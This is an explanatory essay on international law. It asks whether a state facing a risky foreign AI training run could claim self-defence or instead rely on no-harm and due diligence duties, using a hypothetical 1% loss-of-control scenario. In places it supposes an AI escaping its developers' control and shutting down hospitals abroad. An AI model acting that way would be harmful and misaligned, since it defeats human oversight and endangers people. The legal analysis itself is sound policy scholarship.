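# Treating dangerous AI training abroad as an ultrahazardous activity rather than an armed attack

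## What are the two ways to describe a dangerous foreign AI project in law?

International law, the rules that bind states in their dealings with one another, partly concerns dangers that start in one country and do damage in another. AI training may be a new danger of this kind. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, including the stage in which the model practises tasks with tools. Some researchers and officials worry that a run could end in loss of control, meaning an AI system acting outside its developers' instructions in ways they cannot reliably stop. No court has yet applied international law to a training run, so a government that fears one abroad has to argue from rules that states made for other purposes.

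A state that a foreign AI project may harm (the threatened state) can make either of two legal arguments. It can call the project an armed attack, or the imminent threat of one, and claim a right to defend itself by force. Or it can treat the project as a lawful but dangerous activity, like a chemical plant near its border, and claim that the state where the project runs (the host state) has neglected its duty to keep serious harm from crossing into other countries.

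### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a private laboratory in State A begins a five-month AI training run. The laboratory's own tests suggest a 1% chance that it will lose control of the AI, causing deaths abroad. State B learns of the run in week three and objects.

Nothing has gone wrong yet, and the laboratory itself puts the chance that something will at 1%. State B has a little over four months to address that risk. State A is the host state and State B the threatened state, but a company is doing the training, which matters a good deal for what State B can say about State A.

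A government in State B's position would not be alone in worrying. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) cite warnings from senior officials. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke at Davos in January 2024 of an "existential threat". They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That survey measures opinion and is four years old. Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists have reached no consensus, and that most of the experts who give these warnings think the risk is unclear rather than high. But State B is better placed in one respect than someone who signs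 an open letter, because its estimate comes from the people running the project.

### Where the rules come from

States make most international law themselves. The usual list of its sources is Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, which settles disputes between states. The list's drafters wrote it in 1920 for the Court's predecessor, as the International Court of Justice (2019) has recounted. Under Article 38, the Court applies treaties, custom and general principles of law. It may also consult judicial decisions and the writings of leading scholars, but only as "subsidiary means" of finding out what the rules are.

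A treaty binds the states that join it. If States A and B had one on AI training, its wording would largely decide their dispute. They have no such treaty in this hypothetical case, so the dispute depends mostly on customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

The fullest official guide to customary international law is the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). It comes from the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up to codify and develop international law. Under the *Draft conclusions*, a rule of custom needs two things, each with its own evidence. States must behave in a certain way, and they must do so because they think the law requires or allows it. Practice without that belief is only a habit and binds no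 state, while a belief that states don't act on is "mere aspiration". In the *Asylum* case, the International Court of Justice declined to find a rule on diplomatic asylum because states' practice was contradictory and influenced by political convenience.

Under the International Law Commission's guide, customary law comes mainly from the practice of states, and in some cases from that of international organisations. Private companies cannot create it. A safety policy that every AI laboratory adopted would therefore still not be a customary rule, although it might be evidence of what careful conduct looks like. A threatened state will probably find little practice about training runs specifically, so it will have to deduce a rule from a broader one about dangerous activities. The Commission allows some deduction of this kind where the broader rule itself rests on general practice, but it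 urges caution. Much of the argument about AI depends on how much deduction is allowed.

The Commission also writes draft rules on particular subjects, and two of its texts from 2001 matter for State B. The responsibility articles set out when a state has broken international law and what follows. The draft articles on prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities (the prevention articles) cover dangerous activities whose effects may cross a border. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission* (2006) reprints both. Neither text is a treaty. In its resolution of December 2001, the General Assembly "takes note" of the responsibility articles and commends them to governments, leaving open whether states will ever adopt them. The Commission drafted the prevention articles as a framework convention,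 so they open with "The States Parties", but the Assembly only took note of those too.

A draft of this sort can still carry great weight. Lekkas (2022), in *The Uses of the Outputs of the International Law Commission*, says that such texts have "no binding effect as such" but shows that courts rely on them heavily. By 2017, a UN count of references to the responsibility articles before international courts and other bodies had reached nearly 1,400. That figure includes parties' arguments and individual judges' opinions, so it measures how often the articles are mentioned more than how often courts base decisions on them. Firmer evidence is that the International Court of Justice has relied on the Commission's texts in at least 25 judgments. A draft can have this influence because it may describe a rule that already binds states as custom. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, makes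 this point about the responsibility articles, which are not themselves a source of law.

Lekkas's count of references does not cover the prevention articles. The main claim for their authority comes from Pemmaraju (2023), who reports in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that their principles now count as customary law because courts have confirmed the various components. He names a duty of care that grows with the risk, prior authorisation based on a risk assessment, and cooperation with the states that may suffer. Pemmaraju was the Commission's Special Rapporteur, the member who steers a topic, when it finished these articles, so he is well informed but hardly detached. Even if courts have confirmed some components, that does not make all nineteen articles law, and anyone who relies on a particular article against State A should check whether a court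 has endorsed that part.

A judgment binds only the states that took part in the case. The International Court of Justice can hear only cases between states that have consented, by special agreement, by a clause in a treaty (over 300 treaties contain one) or by a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. A judgment does not bind later courts either. In the International Law Commission's *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025), a text at first reading, the drafting committee wrote that courts may follow earlier decisions on the same or similar issues but need not. It suggested weighing a decision by such things as the quality of its reasoning, its reception by states and its agreement with other decisions. The *Pulp Mills* judgment of 2010, about factories that Uruguay licensed on a river it shares with Argentina, therefore binds only those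 two countries. State B could still cite it against State A, and would have good reason to.

An advisory opinion is the Court's answer to a legal question from a UN body. It is not binding, and the body that asked generally decides what to do with it. Brown (2025), speaking as a judge, holds that pronouncements in advisory opinions carry "no less weight and authority" than those in judgments, and that they limit a state's freedom to declare its own conduct lawful. Governments may not all share that view, but advisory opinions do have influence. *In a general manner*, a reflection from the European Society of International Law (ESIL) a year after the Court's advisory opinion on climate change, traces that opinion's effect on the framing of two new topics before the Commission.

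### When a state is responsible

In its simplest form, state responsibility arises when conduct breaches a rule that binds the state and international law treats that conduct as the state's own, which lawyers call attribution. Legal consequences then follow. Article 2 of the responsibility articles covers breach and attribution, and applies to failures to act as well as acts. The rule must come from a treaty or from custom. A state cannot escape responsibility by pointing to its own legislation, so laws permitting the training run would not help State A.

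The private laboratory's conduct is hard to attribute to State A. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as ministries, legislatures and courts, even when officials exceed their instructions. It is also responsible for the conduct of bodies that its law gives governmental powers, of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for any conduct that it later adopts as its own. An ordinary company fits none of these descriptions. A licence does not obviously change that, since permitting an activity is different from directing it. If the laboratory loses control of its model and people in State B die, the training run is still the company's conduct, not State A's.

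State A may still have done something wrong if its legislature passed no law on dangerous training runs and its regulator didn't read the test results. Both are organs of the state, so their omissions are attributable to State A, and State B needs only a rule that required them to act. Pemmaraju finds one in the duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take the care that the risk calls for but not to guarantee the result. He writes that when a private enterprise carries on the activity, the state must set up a suitable regulatory framework and apply it.

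How much a government must know before it can be at fault was contentious while the Commission was drafting. Several developing countries hosted plants run by foreign multinationals and had little means of judging the risks. The example everyone had in mind was Bhopal, the gas disaster in India at a plant controlled by Union Carbide, an American company. In 1989 Julio Barbosa, an earlier Special Rapporteur, proposed holding the host state to its duties only if it "knew or had means of knowing" of the activity. He later shifted to a presumption that it did know, which did not satisfy the developing countries. Neither formula appears in the 2001 articles, though lawyers still treat knowledge of a risk as one measure of due diligence. State A could make the same complaint about AI, because its ministry lacks the laboratory's understanding of the model. In the invented case, this complaint weakens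 from week three, because by then State B has objected and State A knows what to ask.

If State A is responsible, Articles 29 to 31 in the Convention on Biological Diversity compilation require it to keep performing the duty it broke, stop the breach if it is continuing, offer assurances against repetition if circumstances require them, and make full reparation for any injury. Reparation can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving satisfaction, such as a formal apology.

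### The two claims

To make the **armed-attack claim**, State B would have to show that the training run is an armed attack (the grave use of force that permits self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter) or that such an attack is imminent. It would also have to explain why it may use force on State A's territory when a private company is doing the training. Its response would have to stay within the limits of self-defence, such as necessity and proportionality. State B would not have to show that State A had been careless. If the claim succeeded, State B could lawfully use force to stop the run, for example by bombing the data centre, without State A's consent or a court's prior permission. Under Article 21 of the responsibility articles, a lawful measure of self-defence under the Charter is not wrongful.

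**The hazardous-activity claim.** State B would rely on the no-harm principle, a state's duty to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states. It would have to show that this duty covers AI training, that the run carries a risk of such harm, and that State A failed to take due care, perhaps by requiring no authorisation or by licensing the run without an impact assessment, a prior study of the harm it could do, including abroad. It would not have to show that State A ran the laboratory or intended harm. If the claim succeeded, State B would be entitled to demand that State A meet its duties and repair any injury its breach had caused. State B could go to court if both states had accepted the court's jurisdiction. It could also take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that the law excuses because they respond to another state's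 breach and aim to end it. Countermeasures may not involve force. State B could not veto the run, since, as Pemmaraju explains, the host state must notify, consult and negotiate in good faith but does not need its neighbour's consent.

State B could plead both claims, but only as alternatives, at least where the second rests on the prevention articles. Article 1 limits those articles to activities that international law does not prohibit, and international law prohibits armed attacks. The Commission took up the subject in 1978 because its older project, on wrongful acts, did not cover lawful activities that injure other countries even though people conduct them with care.

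## Could a threatened state call the training run an armed attack?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and State B's lawyers would have to argue that the training run meets that condition.

State B's best argument would go roughly like this. Whether something is an armed attack depends on what happens to the victims, whatever the weapon, so an AI system that kills people abroad is no different from a missile that does. If loss of control would kill a million people, a 1% chance of it equals 10,000 expected deaths. That is more than three times the toll of the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence. Bombing the data centre achieves nothing once the system has escaped, so State B has to act before any harm occurs.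 It should not have to wait while State A knowingly allows a training run that may destroy it.

The argument is worth taking seriously, and people with influence over AI policy make versions of it. But to claim self-defence, State B must satisfy each of several legal requirements.

### A use of force, and its scale and effects

The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and argued that it was protecting El Salvador and other neighbours from Nicaraguan aggression. The International Court of Justice held that only "the most grave forms of the use of force" are armed attacks, and it judged gravity by "scale and effects". If a state sends an armed band across a border, this counts as an armed attack when the same operation by regular troops would have been one rather than a "mere frontier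 incident". Giving rebels weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack, though it may still be unlawful.

Scale is the easiest element for State B to show, since mass deaths would pass any threshold. It can also argue that the means are irrelevant. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) reads *Nicaragua* as making the test depend on effects, not on the type of weapon or the attacker's intentions, and reports that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States judge cyber operations mainly by their consequences. That reading goes further than the cited paragraph of *Nicaragua*, which compares armed bands with regular troops and does not discuss intention. In a later case, *Oil Platforms* (2003), the Court considered whether Iran had aimed its alleged attacks at American ships. It is therefore unsettled whether an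 accident, such as a loss of control, can be an armed attack.

A more basic difficulty is that scale and effects measure how grave a use of force is, so they matter only if force has been used. A computation in a data centre in State A does nothing to anyone in State B. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, calls the time limits of the law of war "myopic" because they cover the starting and fighting of wars but miss the peacetime preparation that shapes them, including the development of military AI. He wants the law to change, and his criticism only makes sense if the law doesn't already cover what State B needs it to cover.

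A passage in *Nicaragua* counts more directly against State B. The United States had argued that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved its aggressive intent. The Court declined to judge this, because no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted one, by treaty or otherwise. If amassing weapons is not an attack, it is hard to see how training a civilian model could be.

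States could sign a treaty with a stricter rule, though State A has not. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for "Protective Actions" against states that try to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. These actions include narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed.

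If the model escaped in, say, week twelve and began shutting down hospitals in State B, State B could point to measurable effects rather than predicted ones, but it would still have to explain why the attack was attributable to State A.

### Whose attack would it be?

Under the ordinary rules of attribution, the laboratory's conduct is not attributed to State A, which has at most given the company a licence. In *Nicaragua*, the Court was prepared to assume that the United States had financed, organised, trained, supplied and equipped the contras, chosen their targets and planned their operations. Even this did not make the contras' abuses of civilians American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place.

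State B might reply that it is defending itself against the company, not against State A. Since 2001 the United States and some other governments have claimed a right to use force against armed groups on the territory of a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Many states and lawyers reject this doctrine. Even its supporters have had in mind groups that are planning attacks, whereas the company is presumably trying to keep control of its model. State B also has little basis for calling State A unwilling or unable in week three, because State A has only just received State B's objection.

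Attribution would not be a problem if State A's army ran the project itself. Some fears about superintelligence concern government projects, or company projects that a government directs, and a threatened state should find out early which kind it faces. But army control would not change the nature of a training run, so State B would still face every other difficulty in calling it an armed attack.

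### How close must the attack be?

Article 51 allows self-defence if an armed attack "occurs". Many governments, but not all, accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack. The Court did not rule on this in *Nicaragua* because both sides had argued only about attacks that had already happened.

The classic test comes from the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces from Canada crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels against British rule. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that the force used must not be unreasonable or excessive. State B falls far short of this test, because it faces a 1% risk and has more than four months to deliberate.

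Several governments now think Webster's formula too strict for modern threats. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed weighing five factors:

- how immediate the threat is
- how probable an attack is
- whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of attacks
- how much harm it would do
- whether there will be another chance to act effectively with less collateral damage

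A state needs "a reasonable and objective basis" for thinking an attack is imminent, in wording quoted by the legal journal Justice. It does not have to know where the attack will fall or exactly what form it will take.

State B has a much stronger argument in this version. The potential harm is enormous, and the laboratory's own tests are better evidence than most intelligence reports. The last factor also favors State B more as time passes. In week three, State B still has many other things to try, but by week twenty, if State A has refused every request for information and the dangerous stage of training is about to start, State B could argue with some force that this is its last chance to act.

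The probability is still a problem, because it is 1% on the best evidence anyone has. Waiting also wouldn't solve a second problem, which is that Bethlehem was writing about terrorists and other armed groups. They have decided to attack, or are at least planning to, and the uncertainty is about when and where. Nobody in State A has decided to attack State B. A last chance to prevent an accident is a good reason for urgency, but not for classifying the accident as an attack.

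Some scholars would drop the requirement of imminence. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard (2022) argue for letting AI systems authorise pre-emptive self-defence against grave threats that are not imminent. They discuss AI as the defender's decision-maker, not as the threat, and call their position "highly provocative". State B could borrow their argument, but only as a proposal to change the law.

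### Necessity and proportionality

Both sides in *Nicaragua* agreed that self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Necessity means, roughly, that nothing short of force would be enough. By week three, State B has objected once, but it has not asked for the test results, proposed extra safeguards, offered to send its own experts or gone to the Security Council. Until it has tried at least some of these, it will struggle to show that bombing was necessary.

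The threatened state has a stronger case on proportionality. If the danger really is mass death, a night-time strike on one building is a modest response, even allowing for the risk to people who work there. But the strike might not stop the run. Laboratories save copies of a model during training, so a company that loses one data centre may be able to resume in another. A strike that only delays the run by a few weeks is harder to defend as necessary, and it would probably end any cooperation from State A.

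Article 51 also requires a state to report its self-defence to the Security Council immediately. In *Nicaragua* the Court said that failing to report may suggest that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence. State B would therefore weaken its legal argument if it destroyed the data centre secretly and claimed self-defence only later.

### Is a bid for superintelligence an act of war?

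Much of the legal writing about AI and force concerns military uses of AI. The eleven articles in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026) cover topics such as targeting, naval operations and criminal liability. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, come closer to State B's problem in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which draws on their chapter in a 2024 book. They ask whether the United States could lawfully interfere with the data China uses to develop AI, and consider as part of the answer whether China's AI development is itself a wrong against the United States.

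They conclude that the training run is "extremely unlikely" to be a use of force or an imminent armed attack, which rules out self-defence. They also think that in most cases it is not a prohibited intervention, a lesser wrong that requires one state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. A country that gets better at AI may worry its rivals a great deal without coercing them.

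Corn and Jensen were looking for lawful ways to slow China down, and a right of self-defence would have been the most powerful, so it is significant that they did not find one. However, their conclusion is about AI research in general, and they do not consider a training run whose own developers report a chance of mass death. State B could fairly say that its case is worse, but it could not easily argue that the added danger supplies the use of force they found missing, since a more dangerous project is still not a use of force.

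The opposing view comes from strategists. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". The paper defends mutual assured AI malfunction, an earlier proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which states would deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. It argues that if one state alone had superintelligence, it could invent new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and perhaps make its rivals' nuclear deterrents useless. No promise of good behaviour would reassure those rivals, because they could not enforce it. They would therefore see the project as an imminent threat to their existence, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they would be right.

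In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, an American policy institute, had already objected to the proposal, calling threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state bidding for total power is the coercive one, and that threatening to sabotage its project can be a proportionate response.

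Hendrycks and Khoja's argument may be right as strategy, but it has a large legal gap because they do not test it against the Charter's standard, which is an armed attack rather than an act of war. The Court's passage on armaments also counts against them, since under it a state's military strength is its own affair unless it has agreed otherwise. They might reply that the judges in 1986 were thinking of tanks and helicopters, and that a weapon that permanently ends the balance of power is different. That reply is reasonable, but no court or treaty has adopted it.

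Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede this. They accept that governments do not yet widely regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger. Customary law can change in that way, but State B's lawyers have to work with the law as it stands during the five-month run.

The argument also fits State B's complaint badly, because most of it concerns a rival that succeeds and then uses its power, while State B fears that a company will lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja do say that even a state's allies would be justified in grave concern about loss of control. That concern is a good reason to demand safeguards, but it falls short of a right to bomb an ally.

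Mazarr has since developed the RAND side's criticism in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", with no obvious threshold at which to attack, and he argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Two states watching each other for such a threshold could end up in what he and his colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr is making a point about stability, but a lawyer can use it, because a state that cannot tell when the danger will arrive cannot show that it is imminent.

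Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence works without precise red lines, and that legal standards also use imprecise words like "reasonable". That seems right about deterrence, where some vagueness can make a rival more careful. But to claim self-defence, State B would have to justify a specific strike using the evidence it had that morning. It knows more than Mazarr assumes a rival would, because of the laboratory's tests, but those tests indicate that the run will probably cause no harm.

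### How other states have reacted to preventive strikes

The nearest precedents involve nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel said it had acted in self-defence because Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Twelve days later the Security Council, in Resolution 487, unanimously condemned the strike as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The United States voted in favour, though its ambassador said this was because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means.

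State B's situation closely resembles Israel's. In both cases a government fears what an unfinished facility could do later, and a single air raid could destroy it. Israel had some advantages that State B lacks, since Osirak was a government project and Iraq was openly hostile. But Iraq's reactor was under international inspection, as the Council stressed, while no inspectors visit State A's laboratory, so State B could argue that it has fewer peaceful means to exhaust. The Council's unanimous condemnation of a preventive strike is strong evidence of what states then thought the law was, although the Council is a political body and its resolution is not a court judgment.

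Reactions to the strikes on Iran were much more divided. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites from 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. After the first attacks, the leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, affirmed that Israel had a right to defend itself. In July the BRICS countries, which include China, India, Russia and Brazil, condemned the strikes as a violation of international law.

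The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of nuclear talks in Geneva, and killed its supreme leader. In the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, international lawyer Davit Khachatryan says the attack was indisputably illegal because Iran was not attacking either country at the time and the Security Council had not authorised force. He also reports that France, Germany and the United Kingdom called on Iran to negotiate and avoided saying whether the strikes were lawful, while Australia's prime minister supported them as a way to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Khachatryan fears that such responses legitimise the theory that a state may attack because it expects another to become dangerous.

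They may do so over time, but they are limited evidence of what the law is today. A government that carefully avoids the legal question gives little evidence that it thinks the law allows such strikes. Australia's statement gives a purpose for the strikes but not a legal ground. The Council could not have repeated its 1981 condemnation without American consent, because the United States has a veto.

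The Iranian cases suggest that a powerful State B's allies could well keep quiet about a strike on State A, but they are weak evidence for much more. Israel and Iran had fired missiles at each other in 2024, and governments had argued about Iran's nuclear programme for two decades before the bombing began, while State B has known about the training run for less than a month.

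## Where does the duty not to harm other states come from, and does it reach AI?

If the training run is not an armed attack, State B must identify another rule that State A has broken. The usual candidate is the no-harm principle, which lawyers derive from a few arbitral awards, judgments and advisory opinions. Few governments would now deny that the duty exists, but it is much less settled whether it extends to harm from an AI system, because most of these authorities concern pollution and none concerns software.

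Ridings (2024), in *La diligence due en droit international*, traces the idea of diligence to nineteenth-century rules on neutrality and on the protection of foreigners and their property, which predate concern about pollution. During the American Civil War, for example, private British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*. In 1872 arbitrators ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for failing to stop them, and said that a neutral state's care should be proportionate to the risk. That reasoning would help State B, but the duty came from a treaty between Britain and the United States, and Kenny (2023), in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*, points out that other states never accepted the arbitrators' account of due diligence.

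### Smelter fumes and sea mines

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a private company's smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Under a 1935 treaty, Canada paid the United States $350,000 for the damage up to the end of 1931, and the two countries sent the rest of the dispute to arbitration. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938. In its final decision, in 1941, it held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. It also limited the smelter's future emissions.

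Much of this award would help State B. The polluter was a company, and the tribunal held that, even apart from the treaty, Canada had to ensure that the company's conduct was consistent with Canada's own international obligations. The losses fell mostly on farmers and landowners, and few people then thought of the environment as a separate field of law. Because the arbitrators knew of no international decision on air pollution, they reasoned from US Supreme Court cases between American states. State B would be asking a court to reason by analogy in a similar way, although the 1935 treaty had directed the arbitrators to consult American law.

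However, the fumes had been doing damage for years when the tribunal ruled. Mass deaths would be of serious consequence, but State B can't yet produce evidence of any injury, only a laboratory's estimate that one might happen.

People who argue for a general duty not to harm other states rely heavily on *Corfu Channel* (1949) because the case did not concern pollution. In October 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it concluded from indirect evidence that Albania must have known about them. Albania should therefore have told shipping about the minefield and warned the approaching British ships. Among its reasons, the Court said that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory to infringe the rights of other states.

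In Kenny's view, Albania's duty in the Corfu Channel case came from a specific rule, the right of foreign ships to pass peacefully through coastal waters, and the judgment did not create a general duty of diligence. The facts support him, since the case was about ships in a strait. But the Court also relied on "elementary considerations of humanity", which don't depend on a right of passage, and it described a state's duty over the use of its territory in general terms.

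UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute, draws two conditions for the duty from the *Corfu Channel* judgment. The state must know of a potential harm to another state's rights, and it must have a real possibility of preventing or reducing that harm by reasonable action. State A probably meets both by week three, because State B has told it about the run and State A can regulate a company on its own soil.

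But the mines in *Corfu Channel* were already in the water, whereas training a model does not in itself infringe any right of State B. If the model escaped and State A knew of it, the case would give State B a strong argument that State A had to warn it at once, but the case is less useful before then.

### What the International Court has said about nuclear weapons and the climate

In a 1996 advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice confirmed that every state has a general obligation to make sure that what people do under its jurisdiction and control respects the environment elsewhere, both in other countries and in places that no state controls. It called this obligation "part of the corpus of international law relating to the environment". The Court did not agree with some governments that environmental law already ruled out the threat or use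 of these weapons.

The last four words of that phrase are a problem for State B. Its lawyers could cite the Court's statement elsewhere in the opinion that the environment includes "the very health of human beings". On that view, a model that sabotaged water treatment plants or helped someone release a pathogen would cause environmental harm, but one that crashed a foreign banking system would not, even if it ruined many people financially.

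The advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 is stronger. The Court held that states have a customary duty to use all means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate system. It described the standard of diligence as stringent because the threat is so serious. It also held that a state can breach its duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, which is very close to State B's complaint against State A.

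The Court added that states owe this duty to all other states (an obligation *erga omnes*). A country that has suffered no particular injury can therefore still demand that a polluting state stop. This could matter a good deal for AI, because a system that its developers could not stop might do damage on any continent, whereas fumes mostly harm neighbouring countries. If the same rule applied, a State C on the other side of the world could join State B in objecting to the training run.

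There are good reasons to doubt that a court would simply apply the opinion to AI. When the Court used the word "stringent", it relied on a large body of climate science whose main findings governments had approved. No comparable body of science exists for loss of control, on which scientists still disagree. The Court was also interpreting the law on the climate, a shared resource that nearly every state has already promised by treaty to protect.

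A month after the opinion, the Institute of International Law, a private association of leading international lawyers, adopted a resolution on the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere. *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) treats a "low probability of disastrous impacts" as a risk that states must guard against, and it lets any state complain of a breach. Both features would help State B, but the resolution covers only the natural environment. The Institute had chosen that subject, so the omission of other dangers doesn't suggest that it thought the duty was limited to environmental harm.

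### Does the duty cover harm done through computers?

For more than a decade, governments and scholars have disagreed about whether a state must stop harmful cyber operations that start in its territory or pass through it. This dispute is the closest existing parallel to State B's argument, and it shows how hard it is to extend a duty from environmental law to another field.

Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) make the most developed case for a duty in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*. They argue that international law applies to new technologies by default, so states already have a "patchwork" of duties to protect others from online harm. These include the *Corfu Channel* duty, the no-harm principle, and obligations under human rights law and the law of war. They think lawyers have wasted effort looking for a special cyber rule. They can cite the experts behind the second edition of the *Tallinn Manual*,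 an influential academic study of the law on cyber operations, who agreed that customary law requires states to exercise due diligence over cyber operations from their territory.

Coco and Dias (2024) apply their argument to AI in *‘Handle with Care’*. In one example, a state allows companies to use facial recognition on ethnic groups in another country, although the software was never trained to recognise them. They say the state should have known that harm could follow, because researchers have documented that AI tends to fail outside the conditions it was trained for. They also think a state might breach the no-harm principle if AI-powered robots being tested in its territory did significant harm in another state. The robot example is fairly close to State B's case. Companies would be developing an AI system rather than attacking anyone, and the injury would be an accident.

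Coco and Dias answer the objection that no-harm is an environmental rule by pointing out that early disputes concerned weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. They also quote Robert Quentin-Baxter, who led the International Law Commission's early work on the subject and wrote in 1983 that there was "never an intention" to reduce it to ecological questions. His statement is good evidence of what one important drafter wanted, but a customary rule depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires.

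The Commission limited its 2001 prevention articles to activities with physical consequences abroad. Coco and Dias argue that the customary duty behind the articles is wider and already covers some non-physical harm, such as anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. These examples could be stronger. Anxiety about a reactor is not a physical injury, but the reactor is a physical danger, so the example does little to support a complaint about disinformation or stolen data.

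Some governments agree with them. Costa Rica's official position on international law in cyberspace is that states must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to persons, property or the environment in other states. In its view, this duty goes beyond ecological damage and covers non-physical harm, including harm done through computer networks. Coco and Dias report that Finland, France and the Netherlands have also described due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation. A court would look for many more such statements, from every region, before finding a general custom.

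The case against a binding duty starts with a 2015 norm from a UN group of governmental experts, who wrote that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for wrongful acts using information technology. The group labelled the norm voluntary and non-binding. Kenny considers that label decisive, arguing that governments discussed the matter at length and deliberately chose not to bind themselves. Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have each expressed doubts about a binding rule, according to Coco and de Souza Dias, though New Zealand's and Britain's doubts seem less clear-cut.

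The UN's later talks did not settle the question, and supporters of a stronger text have not been able to get one. In the final report of a working group open to all UN members, states again recalled the 11 "voluntary, non-binding norms" (UN OEWG, 2025). Digital Watch, which follows digital policy negotiations, reports that the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed with how the draft handled due diligence and other legal topics.

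Kenny also argues that the International Court of Justice first finds a specific rule and only then asks whether that rule requires diligence. In its 2007 judgment on Serbia's failure to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, the Court warned that the duty to prevent genocide was not a model for every other duty of prevention. Kenny concludes that scholars who find a binding duty in cyberspace are presenting a proposal for new law as existing law.

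Kenny is right that due diligence is a standard of conduct within other rules, not a separate duty, and Coco and de Souza Dias agree. They disagree with him about how far those other rules reach. Kenny places the no-harm duty in environmental law, while Coco and de Souza Dias think it protects people and property from harm of any kind. No court has decided which view is correct.

State B should probably avoid arguing the whole cyber dispute, because its own case differs in ways that mostly help it. Governments are reluctant to accept a duty in cyberspace partly because they fear having to watch all the traffic on their networks. UNIDIR notes that the UN experts tried to calm this fear in 2021 by recording that their norm creates no duty to monitor everything. A five-month training run in a known building is much easier to supervise than anonymous hackers. The voluntary norm also concerns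 internationally wrongful acts, which an accident at a private laboratory usually is not, so governments did not obviously reject a duty to prevent accidents by adopting it.

State B also fears deaths, which almost anyone would count as harm, so it can leave aside disinformation, stolen data and other non-physical harm. It still has to show that the no-harm duty covers deadly accidents that reach it through a computer network instead of air or water. It has a decent argument by analogy, because it would be odd if State A had to prevent a chemical leak from killing people in State B but could ignore software that might kill just as many. But State A could fairly answer that states accepted the duty for pollution, a danger they understood and had argued over for decades, and have accepted nothing of the kind for AI.

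### The International Law Commission's new project

The International Law Commission added due diligence to its programme of work in May 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, as Special Rapporteur, according to its guide to the topic, *Due diligence in international law* (2026). Her first report, dated March 2026, surveys the history and sets out questions. The Commission debated it in July 2026 but has not adopted any draft text, so State B cannot cite the project as a statement of the law.

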